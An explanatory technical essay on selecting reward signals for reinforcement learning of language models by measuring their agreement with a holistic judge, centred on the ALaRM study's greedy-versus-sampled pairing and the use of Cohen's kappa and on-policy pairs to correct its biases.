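# Choosing Reward Signals by Their Agreement with a Holistic Judge

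## Reward signals, decoding strategies and holistic judges

A reward signal is a number that scores a language model's output. Reinforcement learning is a family of training methods that adjust the model to raise that score. Developers usually apply it to a model that can already follow instructions, and they use it for qualities that are easier to recognise than to demonstrate, such as how helpful an answer is or how natural a translation sounds. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of the field, lists human feedback, trained models, hand-written rules, knowledge bases and tools such as compilers as sources of reward. A team training a question-answering model may therefore have half a dozen plausible rewards and no obvious way to tell which would improve the model most. One inexpensive way to narrow the choice is to take pairs of outputs to the same prompt and count how often each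 signal gives the higher score to the output that a judge of overall quality prefers.

### How a reward trains a language model

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the probability of the whole output is the product of the probabilities of the chosen tokens. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over possible outputs for any prompt. Researchers call the model being trained the policy and write π(y | x) for the probability it gives to output y after prompt x. The reward r(x, y) is a single number for that prompt and output. In a game or a robotics task, an action changes the situation that the agent faces next. The language-model case is usually simpler, as Lambert (2026) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, because the whole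 output counts as one action and earns one score, and the next prompt comes from a fixed dataset.

Training is a loop. The policy generates outputs to a batch of prompts, the reward function scores them, and an optimiser changes the model's weights so that high-scoring outputs become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. "High" and "low" need a reference point, so the algorithm subtracts a baseline, roughly the reward it would expect for that prompt. The difference is the advantage, A, and the basic update to the weights θ is

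Δθ ∝ A · ∇ log π(y | x)

The gradient term on the right is the direction in weight space that makes output y more probable. Suppose two answers to one prompt score 0.8 and 0.4 and the baseline is 0.6. The better answer has an advantage of +0.2, so the update raises its probability, and the other has an advantage of −0.2, so the update lowers it. The model learns only from differences between the scores of its own outputs, never from an ideal answer, so the choice of score matters a lot. Many set-ups also subtract a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from the starting model, although Lambert notes that developers of reasoning models now often switch this penalty off.

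Two algorithms recur in the literature on reward selection. One is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). PPO takes several update steps on each batch of samples but removes the incentive to move an action's probability more than a set proportion, such as 20%, from its value at the time of sampling. In language-model training, its baseline usually comes from a second network, the value model, which learns to predict the reward still to come at each token.

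*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which drops the value model and instead samples several outputs for each prompt (64 in the original experiment). It scores the outputs, subtracts the group's average reward from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes outputs that scored above the average more likely and those below it less likely.

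### Greedy decoding and pure sampling

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines a decoding strategy as the rule that selects the next token from the model's probabilities. Suppose that after "The film was" a model can continue only with "good" (probability 0.45), "long" (0.35) or "dull" (0.20). Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so it writes "good" on every run. Pure sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so a hundred runs would give "good" about 45 times, "long" about 35 and "dull" about 20.

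*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) warns against treating sampling as greedy decoding with a little noise. In its example, the top word has probability 0.45, so sampling picks a different word more often than not. The effect compounds over a longer text. If the top token had probability 0.45 at each of three steps, sampling would reproduce the greedy output only 9% of the time (0.45³ ≈ 0.09). Even with a probability of 0.95 at every step, it would reproduce a 100-token greedy answer only about 0.6% of the time.

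So running one model once with each strategy nearly always gives a researcher two different outputs to compare for the same prompt, without needing a second model. Neither output is guaranteed to be better. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019), which defines pure sampling as drawing directly from the model's predicted probabilities, found with the models of its day that pure sampling tended towards incoherence, while strategies that seek out high-probability text produced degenerate writing in other ways. Reinforcement learning also depends on sampling. For example, if all the outputs in a GRPO group were identical, each would have an advantage of zero, and the model would learn nothing from the group.

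### Signals for one aspect, judges of the whole

Most of the automatic signals that take little compute measure one aspect of an output. A factuality model can check each sentence against a set of sources and compute the share it classifies as supported. A grammar checker counts errors, an overlap score compares the wording with a reference text, and length is the number of tokens. Each is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the quality people want. An output can score well on a proxy and still be poor. For example, an answer can be true in every sentence and still miss the question, and a fluent translation can get the meaning wrong.

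An overall preference is a verdict on which of two outputs is better, all things considered. The holistic judge is the source of that verdict, and three kinds are in use.

- **People.** They read both outputs and choose. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, assembled 16,038 such choices by 6,120 people from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models.
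- **A reward model.** This is a model that learns from preference data to give any single output a quality score. The usual training method assumes that the probability of a person preferring output 1 to output 2 is σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the scores and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). A lead of one point then corresponds to a 73% chance of being the preferred output, and a lead of two points to 88%.
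- **A general-purpose language model.** It receives the prompt, both outputs and written instructions on how to judge, and it returns a verdict for one output or for a tie. A widely used set of instructions, which Lambert reproduces, tells the model to disregard the order and the length of the answers.

Of the three judges, people are the closest to what developers care about, but they are also the slowest. The other two are also proxies, and Wu describes the reward model as a stand-in for human judgment. The same reward model may act as the judge during selection and then supply part of the reward in training.

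### The selection problem

The direct way to compare candidate signals is to train one policy on each and see which is best. Frick and colleagues call this the ultimate test for choosing between reward models, but also "prohibitively expensive". Lambert reports that the final reinforcement learning runs for the 32-billion-parameter reasoning version of Olmo 3, an open model, took about five days. The team later continued its best run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs, or roughly 113,000 GPU-hours. Small research models need far less compute, but six candidates with three random seeds each still mean eighteen training runs and eighteen models to evaluate.

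Scoring stored outputs takes very little work by comparison. A researcher generates the pairs once and stores them with one verdict per pair from the holistic judge. Each candidate signal is then used to score every output, and the output with the higher score in each pair counts as the one the signal prefers. Testing another candidate later requires no new outputs or verdicts. The agreement rate is the share of pairs on which the signal and the judge prefer the same output, and the inconsistency is the share on which they prefer different ones. When neither has ties, the two add up to 100%. In *ALARM*, Lai, Wang and colleagues (2024) used this test to decide which signals to train on, pairing greedy outputs with purely sampled ones.

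The table below shows five pairs with invented numbers. The candidate reward signals are a factuality score (the share of supported sentences) and length in tokens (longer is better).

| Pair | Judge prefers | Factuality: greedy / sampled | Same as judge? | Length: greedy / sampled | Same as judge? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | greedy | 0.90 / 0.70 | yes | 80 / 110 | no |
| 2 | greedy | 0.80 / 0.60 | yes | 95 / 70 | yes |
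| 3 | sampled | 0.50 / 0.75 | yes | 60 / 90 | yes |
| 4 | greedy | 0.65 / 0.85 | no | 75 / 120 | no |
| 5 | sampled | 0.70 / 0.90 | yes | 100 / 85 | no |
| **Agreement rate** | | | **4/5 = 80%** | | **2/5 = 40%** |

Factuality has an inconsistency of 20% and length has an inconsistency of 60%, so a team with the budget for one training run would try factuality. Five pairs are far too few for a real decision, because a random signal would match the judge on four or more of them about 19% of the time.

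The direction of a signal is part of its definition, and a reward for brevity would have scored 60% on these same pairs. The count also doesn't measure margins. Factuality would still have scored 80% if every gap in its column had been a hundredth of a point, although PPO and GRPO both use the numerical scores, not only their order.

### Three questions behind one number

Someone who hears that a signal agrees with the judge on 80% of pairs may be hoping for an answer to any of these questions:

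1. Does the signal rank outputs as the judge does?
2. Does the signal track true quality?
3. Will training on the signal improve the model?

The test measures only the ranking, which is reasonable, and researchers outside language modelling do something similar. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) studied rewards for tasks such as insulin dosing and highway driving. For each task, they ranked 500 recorded sequences of behaviour under a candidate reward and under the known correct one, then compared the two rankings using Kendall's rank correlation. Without ties, that correlation equals twice the agreement rate over all possible pairs, minus one, so 80% agreement would correspond to 0.6. Language-model teams seldom have a true reward to compare against, as this study did.

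Agreement with a holistic judge indicates true quality only to the extent that the judge is accurate. Frick and colleagues tested several judges on pairs of answers, one verifiably correct and the other verifiably wrong. With one set of judging instructions, the language model Claude 3.5 picked the correct answer 86% of the time on competition mathematics and 54% of the time on a programming benchmark, where guessing would give 50%. A signal that always agreed with that judge would have a 100% agreement rate on both, but it would be a fair guide to correctness in the mathematics and nearly useless for the code.

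A signal that ranks stored outputs well will not necessarily improve a model when used for training. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark that scores reward models on a fixed set of outputs, compared its scores with the results of PPO training. When a reward model had been built from a different starting model than the policy, even one with a top score often failed to produce a better policy. Frick and colleagues found that among the top reward models on the original RewardBench, higher scores went with worse results after training. These findings are about general reward models, which are stronger candidates than a grammar checker or a token count, and there is little reason to expect narrower signals to be safer. Training also changes the outputs that the signal has to score, which can lead to over-optimisation, where the proxy reward keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls.

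## How the ALaRM study selected its reward signals

The version of the test that pairs a greedy output with a purely sampled one comes from ALaRM, a training method that Lai and colleagues published in August 2024. The team trained T5-large and mT5-base, two small language models described in papers from 2020 and 2021, and used GPT-3.5 to evaluate the results. All three models are far behind current ones, so the size of the gains is a poor guide to what the method would achieve today. The study is still a useful place to start because the selection procedure doesn't depend on the model, and because the team went on to train with the signals it had tested.

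### Why the team wanted a signal that agrees

Lai and colleagues started from the problem that the holistic reward, their name for the reward model's score, is noisy. The reward model learns from people's choices, but people often disagree when they compare two long answers, and different readers want different things from a translation. Narrower judgements, such as whether the sources support a particular sentence, are easier to make accurately.

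One remedy is to add several narrow scores to the holistic one. But the narrow scores can conflict, and the team argued that a weighted sum makes it hard to see which part changed the total. They wanted a "copilot" for the holistic reward, so they proposed keeping only the narrow scores that agree with it most.

This plan uses the holistic reward to choose which additional reward to keep, even though the additional reward is needed because the holistic one is unreliable. This does little harm over thousands of pairs if the holistic reward's errors are random, because random errors pull every candidate's agreement towards 50% without changing the expected order of the candidates. But if the errors are systematic, a candidate that makes the same errors will agree with the holistic reward more often and can be selected for that reason.

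### The procedure step by step

The test takes place after the model has learned from human-written examples and before any reinforcement learning.

1. For each prompt in the training set, the fine-tuned model produces one output by greedy decoding and one by pure sampling.
2. The holistic judge scores both outputs. Lai and colleagues used UltraRM-13B, a reward model with 13 billion parameters, and gave it no extra training for either task. They dropped any pair to which it gave equal scores.
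3. Each candidate signal scores the same two outputs, and the candidate with the lowest inconsistency goes into training.

Some candidate reward signals had to be converted first. A factuality model that checks each sentence gives a long answer more scores than a short one, so adding them up would mix accuracy with length. In training, the team gave each correct sentence 0.5 and each wrong one −0.5. With those values, a three-sentence answer with no errors totals 1.5, while a six-sentence answer with one error totals 2.0, so the answer with a mistake scores higher. The team instead used the share of correct sentences, which is 100% for the first answer and 83% for the second.

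That makes the comparison fairer, but it also means that the team tested one quantity, the share, and trained the model on another, the separate sentence scores. As the example shows, the two can rank outputs differently.

The procedure also has no stated rule for pairs that tie under a candidate signal. UltraRM's scores can take almost any value, so exact ties under the judge are probably rare unless the two outputs are identical. Candidate signals can tie far more often, since some have few possible values. A three-sentence answer, for example, has only four possible factuality rates. If ties count toward the total, a signal that ties often can have low inconsistency even if it frequently disagrees with the judge on the remaining pairs. If a signal ties on 60 of 100 pairs, agrees with the judge on 25 and disagrees on 15, its inconsistency is 15% with ties included and 37.5% without them.

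### The candidates and the winners

Lai and colleagues ran the test on two tasks. The first was long-form question answering, where the model receives an ambiguous factual question with passages from Wikipedia and writes an answer of several sentences. The training set had 3,853 prompts. Three of the four candidates were reward models that Zeqiu Wu and colleagues had built for their 2023 work on fine-grained feedback. The second task was Spanish–English translation of proceedings from the European Parliament, with 63,000 training examples. Its three candidates all came from free software tools.

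| Task | Candidate | What it measures | Unit it scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | **Factuality** (selected) | incorrect or unverified facts | sentence |
| Question answering | Relevance | irrelevance, repetition and incoherence | part of a sentence |
| Question answering | Completeness | how much of the needed information is there | whole answer |
| Question answering | Length | number of tokens | whole answer |
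| Translation | **Grammar** (selected) | errors found by LanguageTool | word |
| Translation | Language confidence | likelihood that the text is in a given language | whole text |
| Translation | Readability | how hard the text is to read | whole text |

The three reward models made errors on held-out data. The factuality model judged 77.8% of sentences correctly, and the relevance model judged 69.6% of sentence parts correctly. The completeness model picked the more complete answer in 70.9% of pairs.

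In question answering, factuality had significantly lower inconsistency than the other three candidates. The team also compared how often each signal preferred the greedy output overall, and factuality again came closest to the holistic reward. This comparison is much weaker evidence. If the judge and a signal each prefer the greedy output on 70 of 100 pairs, they could still disagree on as many as 60, because the totals don't show which pairs those were.

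In translation, the grammar signal had the lowest inconsistency and the better win rates. The paper's written definition of "grammar error rate" is inverted. It divides the number of tokens by the number of errors, which would make a higher rate better and leave the rate undefined for a translation with no errors. The results tables list rates of about 1.2%, with lower counted as better, so the team evidently divided errors by tokens. Anyone repeating this part would need to do the same.

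Those figures also suggest that grammar scores often tied. After training, the translations averaged about 37 tokens, so an error rate of 1.2% comes to less than half an error per translation. Many pairs probably had no detected errors in either translation. Readability and language confidence vary more finely and would tie less often, so part of the grammar signal's advantage may have come from tied pairs.

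### How the selected signal entered the reward

ALaRM uses the selected signal only for outputs that the holistic judge already rates highly. The team first rescaled the holistic reward by subtracting its mean over a set of sampled outputs and dividing by its standard deviation. They then set a threshold of 0.6 for question answering and 0.5 for translation, so that roughly the top 30% of those outputs would pass. If h is the rescaled holistic reward, τ is the threshold and a₁, a₂, … are the selected signal's scores for each sentence or token, the reward is

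- h, if h is below τ
- h + σ(a₁) + σ(a₂) + …, if h is at or above τ

Here σ is the sigmoid function from the reward-model formula, whose values lie between 0 and 1. The team also multiplied the holistic reward by a weight, which they set by trial at 5 for question answering and 3 for translation. The selected signal kept a weight of 1.

The sigmoid keeps an output from losing reward when it passes the threshold. For example, the raw factuality scores of an answer with one correct sentence and three wrong ones add up to −1.0, so without the sigmoid the answer could earn less just above the threshold than just below it. With the sigmoid, a correct sentence adds about 0.62 and a wrong one about 0.38, so the same answer gains about 1.8, while an answer with four correct sentences gains about 2.5. This encourages the model to satisfy the holistic judge first and then improve its factuality, although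 adding a false sentence now also increases the reward.

The grammar signal works the same way at the token level. An incorrect token scores −1 and a correct one 0, which the sigmoid turns into about 0.27 and 0.50.

### What happened in training

Lai and colleagues compared ALaRM with three simpler rewards: the holistic reward alone, the selected signal alone without the sigmoid, and a weighted sum that added the two for every output. They trained each method with PPO on three random seeds. The policy sampled its outputs during training and used greedy decoding for the final evaluation.

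The ALaRM study used GPT-3.5 as an outside evaluator to compare pairs of outputs from different methods. The study ran each comparison twice, with the order of the outputs swapped, and counted it only if GPT-3.5 chose the same output both times. The win rates below are averages against the other three methods, and the ± values show the variation across seeds.

| Training reward | QA: holistic reward | QA: factuality rate | QA: GPT-3.5 win rate | Translation: holistic reward | Translation: grammar error rate | Translation: GPT-3.5 win rate |
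|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holistic only | 0.608 | 73.6% | 43.1 ± 1.8% | 0.919 | 1.203% | 50.4 ± 1.0% |
| Selected signal only | 0.538 | 75.2% | 53.4 ± 4.2% | 0.908 | 1.190% | 48.6 ± 0.9% |
| Weighted sum | 0.598 | 73.8% | 49.4 ± 5.9% | 0.918 | 1.197% | 49.2 ± 2.3% |
| ALaRM | 0.617 | 75.2% | 54.1 ± 2.2% | 0.928 | 1.203% | 51.7 ± 2.1% |

ALaRM had the highest average win rate on both tasks, and it also came first when the team used the holistic reward or the selected signal to pick the winners. I put most weight on the GPT-3.5 columns because ALaRM trained the model to increase the other measures.

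In question answering, the factuality signal clearly helped. GPT-3.5 preferred ALaRM's answers to those of the holistic-only model in 59.1% of the comparisons that counted, and it preferred the factuality-only model's answers to the holistic-only model's in 55.9%. There is much less evidence that the threshold and the sigmoid helped. Against the factuality-only model, ALaRM won 49.2% of the time, and this varied by 4 points across seeds. ALaRM's answers were shorter than the factuality-only model's, averaging 98 tokens against 117, and received a much higher holistic reward. Whether the higher reward means better answers depends on how reliable UltraRM's scores are.

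ALaRM made little difference to translation quality. Against the holistic-only model, it won 51.0% of GPT-3.5's comparisons, give or take 1.7 points. Training on grammar alone was slightly worse than training on the holistic reward alone, and it lowered the grammar error rate by only about one error in every 8,000 tokens. ALaRM didn't lower the average error rate, but it still won 57.8% of comparisons with the holistic-only model when the translation with the lower error rate counted as the winner. This can happen when a few bad translations contain many of the errors, or when most pairs tie and are left out of the count.

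So the test picked a useful signal for one task and a nearly irrelevant one for the other. All the runs in the table used the selected signals, so they can't show whether a rejected candidate would have done worse. The team also trained with each rejected candidate, but its two main evaluators gave different rankings. These extra runs were feasible because each took only about two hours on eight GPUs for question answering and one hour for translation.

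### Similar checks in driving and games

Researchers in other parts of reinforcement learning had already compared reward functions with human preferences about behaviour. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) did this with two imagined cars, one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination and one that stays parked. Almost anyone would prefer the parked car. Of the nine published reward functions for which the researchers could calculate totals, seven scored the crash higher.

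The other two passed that check but failed a stricter one. Knox and colleagues calculated how often a car would have to crash before each reward function scored leaving it parked above driving it. Even for the most cautious of the nine, that rate was about 2,000 times their rough estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers in the United States. A well-chosen pair can therefore expose a serious fault without any sampling, but passing the test on one pair is weak evidence that a reward is sound.

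The trajectory alignment coefficient turns the same idea into a score from −1 to 1. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, defined it as

(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

where P is the number of pairs that the reward and the person order the same way and Q the number that they order in opposite ways. X counts pairs that tie only under the reward, and Y counts pairs that tie only for the person. With no ties, 85% agreement gives 0.70. The imagined signal from earlier, with 25 agreements, 15 disagreements and 60 ties, scores only 0.16, even though its inconsistency is also 15%. The coefficient therefore penalises a signal for failing to take a side, which ALaRM's count may not.

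Muslimani and colleagues then asked 11 reinforcement learning practitioners to choose between pairs of reward functions for a small grid world in which an agent has to find food and water. Participants chose the one that trained the better agent 65% of the time when they saw only the reward functions, and 93% of the time when they also saw the coefficient. This is fairly direct evidence that agreement can predict the result of training, but the conditions were favourable. The judge was in effect perfect, because the "expert" ranking came from the same measure the researchers used to evaluate the agents.

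The follow-up study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), used a person's own judgements. In it, 11 practitioners adjusted the eight weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. Agents trained on the resulting rewards landed on the target 63% of the time if the designer had seen the coefficient and 20% if not. Each group had only five or six people, so the size of that difference is very uncertain.

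*Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) describes the selection step most similar to ALaRM's, applied to a racing game. In each round, the researchers had a language model write ten reward functions and used the coefficient to choose five for training. A second model, which could process video, supplied the preferences between agents. It agreed with human players 74% of the time, while the players agreed with one another 79% of the time.

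Ma and colleagues later checked whether a higher coefficient had predicted which agent this judge would prefer after training. Its predictions were well above chance only when it was computed from about 100 preferences or more. Even this result may overstate its accuracy, because they computed the coefficient from some of the same preferences used to check it. Their main experiment had collected ten preferences per round over four rounds, so they concluded that the filter had probably contributed little.

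ALaRM's smaller task had 3,853 prompts, far above that number, but its pairs were much less varied. Every pair came from a single model, and the two outputs differed only in how that model had chosen its tokens. The racing preferences compared agents trained on different rewards. Muslimani and colleagues recommend deliberately collecting different kinds of behaviour, because a reward can look sound on a narrow sample and be wrong elsewhere.

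## Choosing which outputs to pair

A signal's agreement rate with the judge depends on which pairs of outputs it is averaged over. A grammar checker may agree with the judge on most pairs in which one output has many ungrammatical sentences, but do no better than chance when both outputs are fluent. The choice of pairs therefore determines which differences in quality a signal has to detect.

Lai and colleagues paired a greedy output with a purely sampled one. This takes about as little compute as the test can, and one of the two outputs is often visibly better. But greedy and sampled outputs also differ systematically in likelihood, fluency, repetition and length.

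### How greedy and sampled outputs differ

*The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compares greedy decoding with pure sampling on seven benchmarks. The table gives some of the scores, with each sampled score averaged over at least 16 runs.

| Benchmark | Llama-3-8B: greedy / sampled | Qwen2-7B: greedy / sampled | GPT-4-Turbo: greedy / sampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (code) | 58.5 / 31.8 | 67.7 / 48.2 | 89.6 / 84.1 |
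| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 67.6 / 64.4 | 83.5 / 72.0 | 84.5 / 83.8 |
| Arena-Hard (difficult user requests) | 23.5 / 18.4 | 23.7 / 16.1 | 80.1 / 75.2 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (simpler requests) | 26.8 / 29.2 | 18.2 / 19.1 | 49.6 / 50.1 |

Greedy decoding usually did better, by a wide margin on code, but on AlpacaEval sampling came out slightly ahead. All three models are old. GPT-4-Turbo was the strongest of them and had the smallest gap in every row, so the gap may be smaller still for current models. *EVALOOOP* (2025) found almost none on a test of how many rounds of writing and summarising code a model can sustain. Across 13 models, greedy decoding averaged 6.38 rounds and sampling 6.37, although the sampling there used a temperature setting and may have been less random than pure sampling. (Temperature controls how random the sampling is: 0 amounts to greedy decoding and 1 to pure sampling.)

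The difference in likelihood is much larger. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, the typical token in a greedy passage had a probability of about 0.67 under GPT-2, the model that wrote it, compared with about 0.04 for purely sampled passages and about 0.08 for human writing. (These are geometric means, calculated from the paper's perplexity scores.) Sampled text is less likely than human text because models overestimate the probability of unsuitable tokens. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (2024), a survey of decoding methods, says this overestimation is why pure sampling can become incoherent.

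Greedy text has the opposite fault, repetition. About 74% of the greedy GPT-2 passages got stuck repeating a phrase, compared with 0.2% of the purely sampled ones. According to *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* (2022), this happens mainly in open-ended writing, and greedy decoding works well for directed tasks such as translation. But models that write out long chains of reasoning also repeat themselves. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested several on competition mathematics and counted a response as looping if some run of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times. With greedy decoding, the rate was 4% for QwQ-32B, 30% for a small model trained on its outputs and 76% for another small model. The small model trained on QwQ-32B's outputs looped on 51% of the hardest problems and 13% of the easiest. For such a model, the greedy output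 may be the better one on easy prompts and the worse one on hard prompts.

Differences in length are less consistent. Song and colleagues found that greedy outputs were usually slightly shorter. Llama-3-8B's sampled answers were 45% longer than its greedy ones on GSM8K, but 3% shorter on Arena-Hard.

A signal that responds to any of these properties will tend to score one side of the pairs higher, whether or not it measures output quality.

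### When a shared lean looks like agreement

Suppose the judge prefers the greedy output in 70 of 100 pairs. Signal A scores the greedy output higher in 80 pairs, but its choices are independent of the judge's. The two will still both choose the greedy output in 56 pairs (0.7 × 0.8) and the sampled output in 6 (0.3 × 0.2), for an agreement rate of 62%. Signal B scores the greedy output higher in only 50 pairs and agrees with the judge in 60% of pairs.

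| Of 100 pairs | Signal A | Signal B |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and signal both prefer greedy | 56 | 40 |
| Judge prefers greedy, signal prefers sampled | 14 | 30 |
| Judge prefers sampled, signal prefers greedy | 24 | 10 |
| Judge and signal both prefer sampled | 6 | 20 |
| **Agreement rate** | **62%** | **60%** |
| Agreement expected from independent choices | 62% | 50% |
| **Cohen's kappa** | **0** | **0.2** |

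B is the better signal, even though A has higher raw agreement with the judge. A ranks the greedy output higher in 80% of pairs, regardless of which output the judge prefers. B ranks the greedy output higher in 57% of the pairs where the judge prefers it and in 33% of the pairs where the judge prefers the sampled output, so B's rankings carry some information about the judge's.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If p is the share of pairs in which the judge prefers the greedy output and q is the signal's share, independent choices would agree at the rate

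Pₑ = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

With Pₒ for the observed agreement rate, kappa is

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

The numerator is the agreement beyond chance, and the denominator is its maximum possible value. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 when the choices agree only as often as independent ones would, and negative when they agree less often. For B, kappa is (0.60 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.2.

A signal that ignores quality can have even higher raw agreement. One example is the average probability that the policy gives to an output's tokens. This signal would favour the greedy output almost every time, so it would agree with the judge on nearly 70% of pairs, more than A or B, but its kappa would be close to zero. Training on it would push the policy towards its own most predictable text.

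The same problem arises in other comparisons. *V₀* (2026) describes a model that predicts whether a given policy will succeed on a given prompt. The paper points out that a predictor based only on which policy is stronger would do well at comparing two policies on the same prompt, but no better than chance at ranking prompts for a single policy. It therefore requires good scores on both tests.

### What kappa misses

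Kappa corrects for an overall lean towards one side, but not for agreement that arises because the judge and the signal react to the same decoding fault in particular pairs. Suppose the sampled output is nonsense in 40 of 100 pairs, and the judge and a new signal, C, both choose the greedy output in all 40. In the other 60 pairs, C's choices are unrelated to the judge's, and each picks the greedy output half the time. They agree on 30 of those, which brings total agreement to 70%. Each prefers the greedy output in 70 pairs overall, so chance agreement is 58% and kappa is 0.29. That is higher than B's, although C only detects nonsense. Such a signal may help early in training, when some of the policy's samples break down in the same way, but it can't guide the policy any further once the samples stop breaking down.

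Kappa is also unstable when the judge and the signal both lean heavily the same way. If each prefers greedy in 95% of pairs, chance agreement is already 90.5%. Observed agreement of 94% then gives a kappa of 0.37, while 92% gives 0.16, so a change in two pairs out of a hundred cuts kappa by more than half. Papers differ on how to interpret such low values. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of rule-breaking by coding agents, found kappas near or below zero for automated judges that had high raw agreement with people, and attributed most of this to the rarity of violations. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) found a similar pattern among three language models and concluded that they genuinely disagreed about which answers deserved the rare label. Both explanations are plausible, because kappa depends on a handful of cases when one verdict is rare. More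 pairs with the rare verdict would help distinguish between them.

Kappa can be well below the raw agreement rate without indicating a problem. When two verdicts are equally common for both raters, κ = 2Pₒ − 1, so 80% agreement gives 0.60. But a kappa published without the underlying counts is hard to check. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 language-model judges on MT-Bench, where the verdict is a win for either answer or a tie. The best judge had 84.9% agreement and a kappa of 0.511. The paper says such gaps arise because balanced verdicts raise chance agreement, but balance lowers it. With three equally common verdicts, chance agreement would be 33% and the judge's kappa about 0.77. The reported figures imply chance agreement of about 69%, which would require very uneven verdicts or a different calculation. Publishing the counts, as in the table for A and B, would let readers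 see which.

### Why matching win rates are weak evidence

As a supporting check, Lai and colleagues found that the greedy output won on factuality about as often as it won on the holistic reward. This doesn't test whether the two agree on individual pairs. Two independent verdicts that each favour the greedy output 70% of the time would pass the check, but they would agree on only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of pairs.

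Comparing win rates can rule a signal out, because agreement can't exceed 1 − |p − q|, where p and q are the shares of pairs in which the judge and the signal prefer the greedy output. If the judge prefers the greedy output in 70% of pairs and the signal does in 30%, they can agree on at most 60% of pairs. But counting similar win rates in a signal's favour makes the decoding problem worse, because the agreement rate already favours signals that share the judge's preference for greedy outputs. With the judge at 70%, each percentage point increase in the signal's rate adds 0.4 percentage points of agreement by chance alone.

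The win rates are more useful for calculating kappa. Without ties, the two win rates give Pₑ and the inconsistency gives Pₒ, and kappa requires nothing else. Ties would complicate the calculation for ALaRM, because its published win rates leave them out.

### What the reward compares in training

ALaRM's policy sampled its outputs during training, so the reward had to distinguish between sampled outputs. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* explains that drawing tokens one at a time from the full probabilities gives an exact random draw from the model's distribution over whole texts. A long greedy output will hardly ever appear among those draws.

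Researchers call outputs on-policy if they are sampled from the policy in training and off-policy if they come from anywhere else. A greedy output falls in between, because it comes from that policy but through a decoding rule that training doesn't use.

In theory, a reward signal's mistakes matter far more on outputs that the policy is likely to produce. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simplified version of training with one prompt and exact gradients. In the simplest case, the raw score behind an output's probability changes at a rate of π(y) × A(y), the output's current probability times its advantage. If a reward is wrong only about outputs with a very low total probability, training ends up in nearly the same place as with the correct reward.

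On-policy and off-policy accuracy can also rank candidate reward models in opposite orders. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained five reward models on different mixtures of on-policy pairs and pairs from an existing dataset, using a stronger reward model as the standard of true quality. The model trained only on the existing dataset ranked 76.2% of that dataset's pairs correctly and 58.7% of on-policy pairs. The model trained only on on-policy pairs ranked 63.0% of the dataset's pairs correctly and 66.0% of on-policy pairs. Razin and colleagues found that reward models with high off-policy but low on-policy accuracy were poor choices for training.

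Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, found less reason to require on-policy pairs. They made ten reward models by corrupting different shares of the training labels, then treated each in turn as the measure of true quality and the others as proxies. They measured how well a proxy's accuracy predicted the result of PPO training. The rank correlation was 0.65 when the test outputs came from the policy's own starting model, 0.53 to 0.60 when they came from one of three other models, and 0.61 for a mixed benchmark. The starting model's advantage is small, given an uncertainty of about 0.04 on most of these figures. For a simpler method that picks the best of several outputs, the policy's own outputs gave the lowest correlation.

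The two studies are easier to reconcile given how their reward models differed. Wen and colleagues varied the amount of random error, which probably lowers accuracy on all kinds of output together. Razin and colleagues varied the kind of output each model learned from. Factuality, grammar and length are different kinds of signal rather than noisier and cleaner versions of one signal, so Razin and colleagues' result seems the better guide to choosing among them.

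### Other ways to make pairs

| Pair | What it represents | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy and sampled | a fixed, predictable output against a random one | two outputs per prompt | shared lean towards one side |
| Two samples with the same settings | what the reward compares in training | two outputs per prompt, but many more prompts | small gaps and noisy verdicts |
| Different temperatures | a range from cautious to erratic text | one output per temperature | a similar lean, often milder |
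| Best and worst of n samples | the extremes of the policy's current range | n outputs and n judge scores | the judge's errors affect which outputs are in the test |
| Outputs of different models | a wide range of styles and abilities | access to other models, or an existing dataset | shared lean towards the stronger model |
| Outputs of later checkpoints | text that training may lead to | at least one training run | specific to the reward used in that run |

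Two samples drawn with the same settings match training most closely, and they remove the shared lean toward one side because neither side is special. If the labels "first" and "second" are assigned at random, chance agreement is 50%, so kappa is 2Pₒ − 1 and ranks the candidates in the same order as raw agreement. It is also easy to get more pairs from each prompt. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) compared two reward functions on eight samples for each of 128 prompts and found an average rank correlation of 0.80 within prompts. A reward model can judge all 28 pairs among eight samples from just eight scores, but a person or language model that compares two outputs at a time may need up to 28 comparisons.

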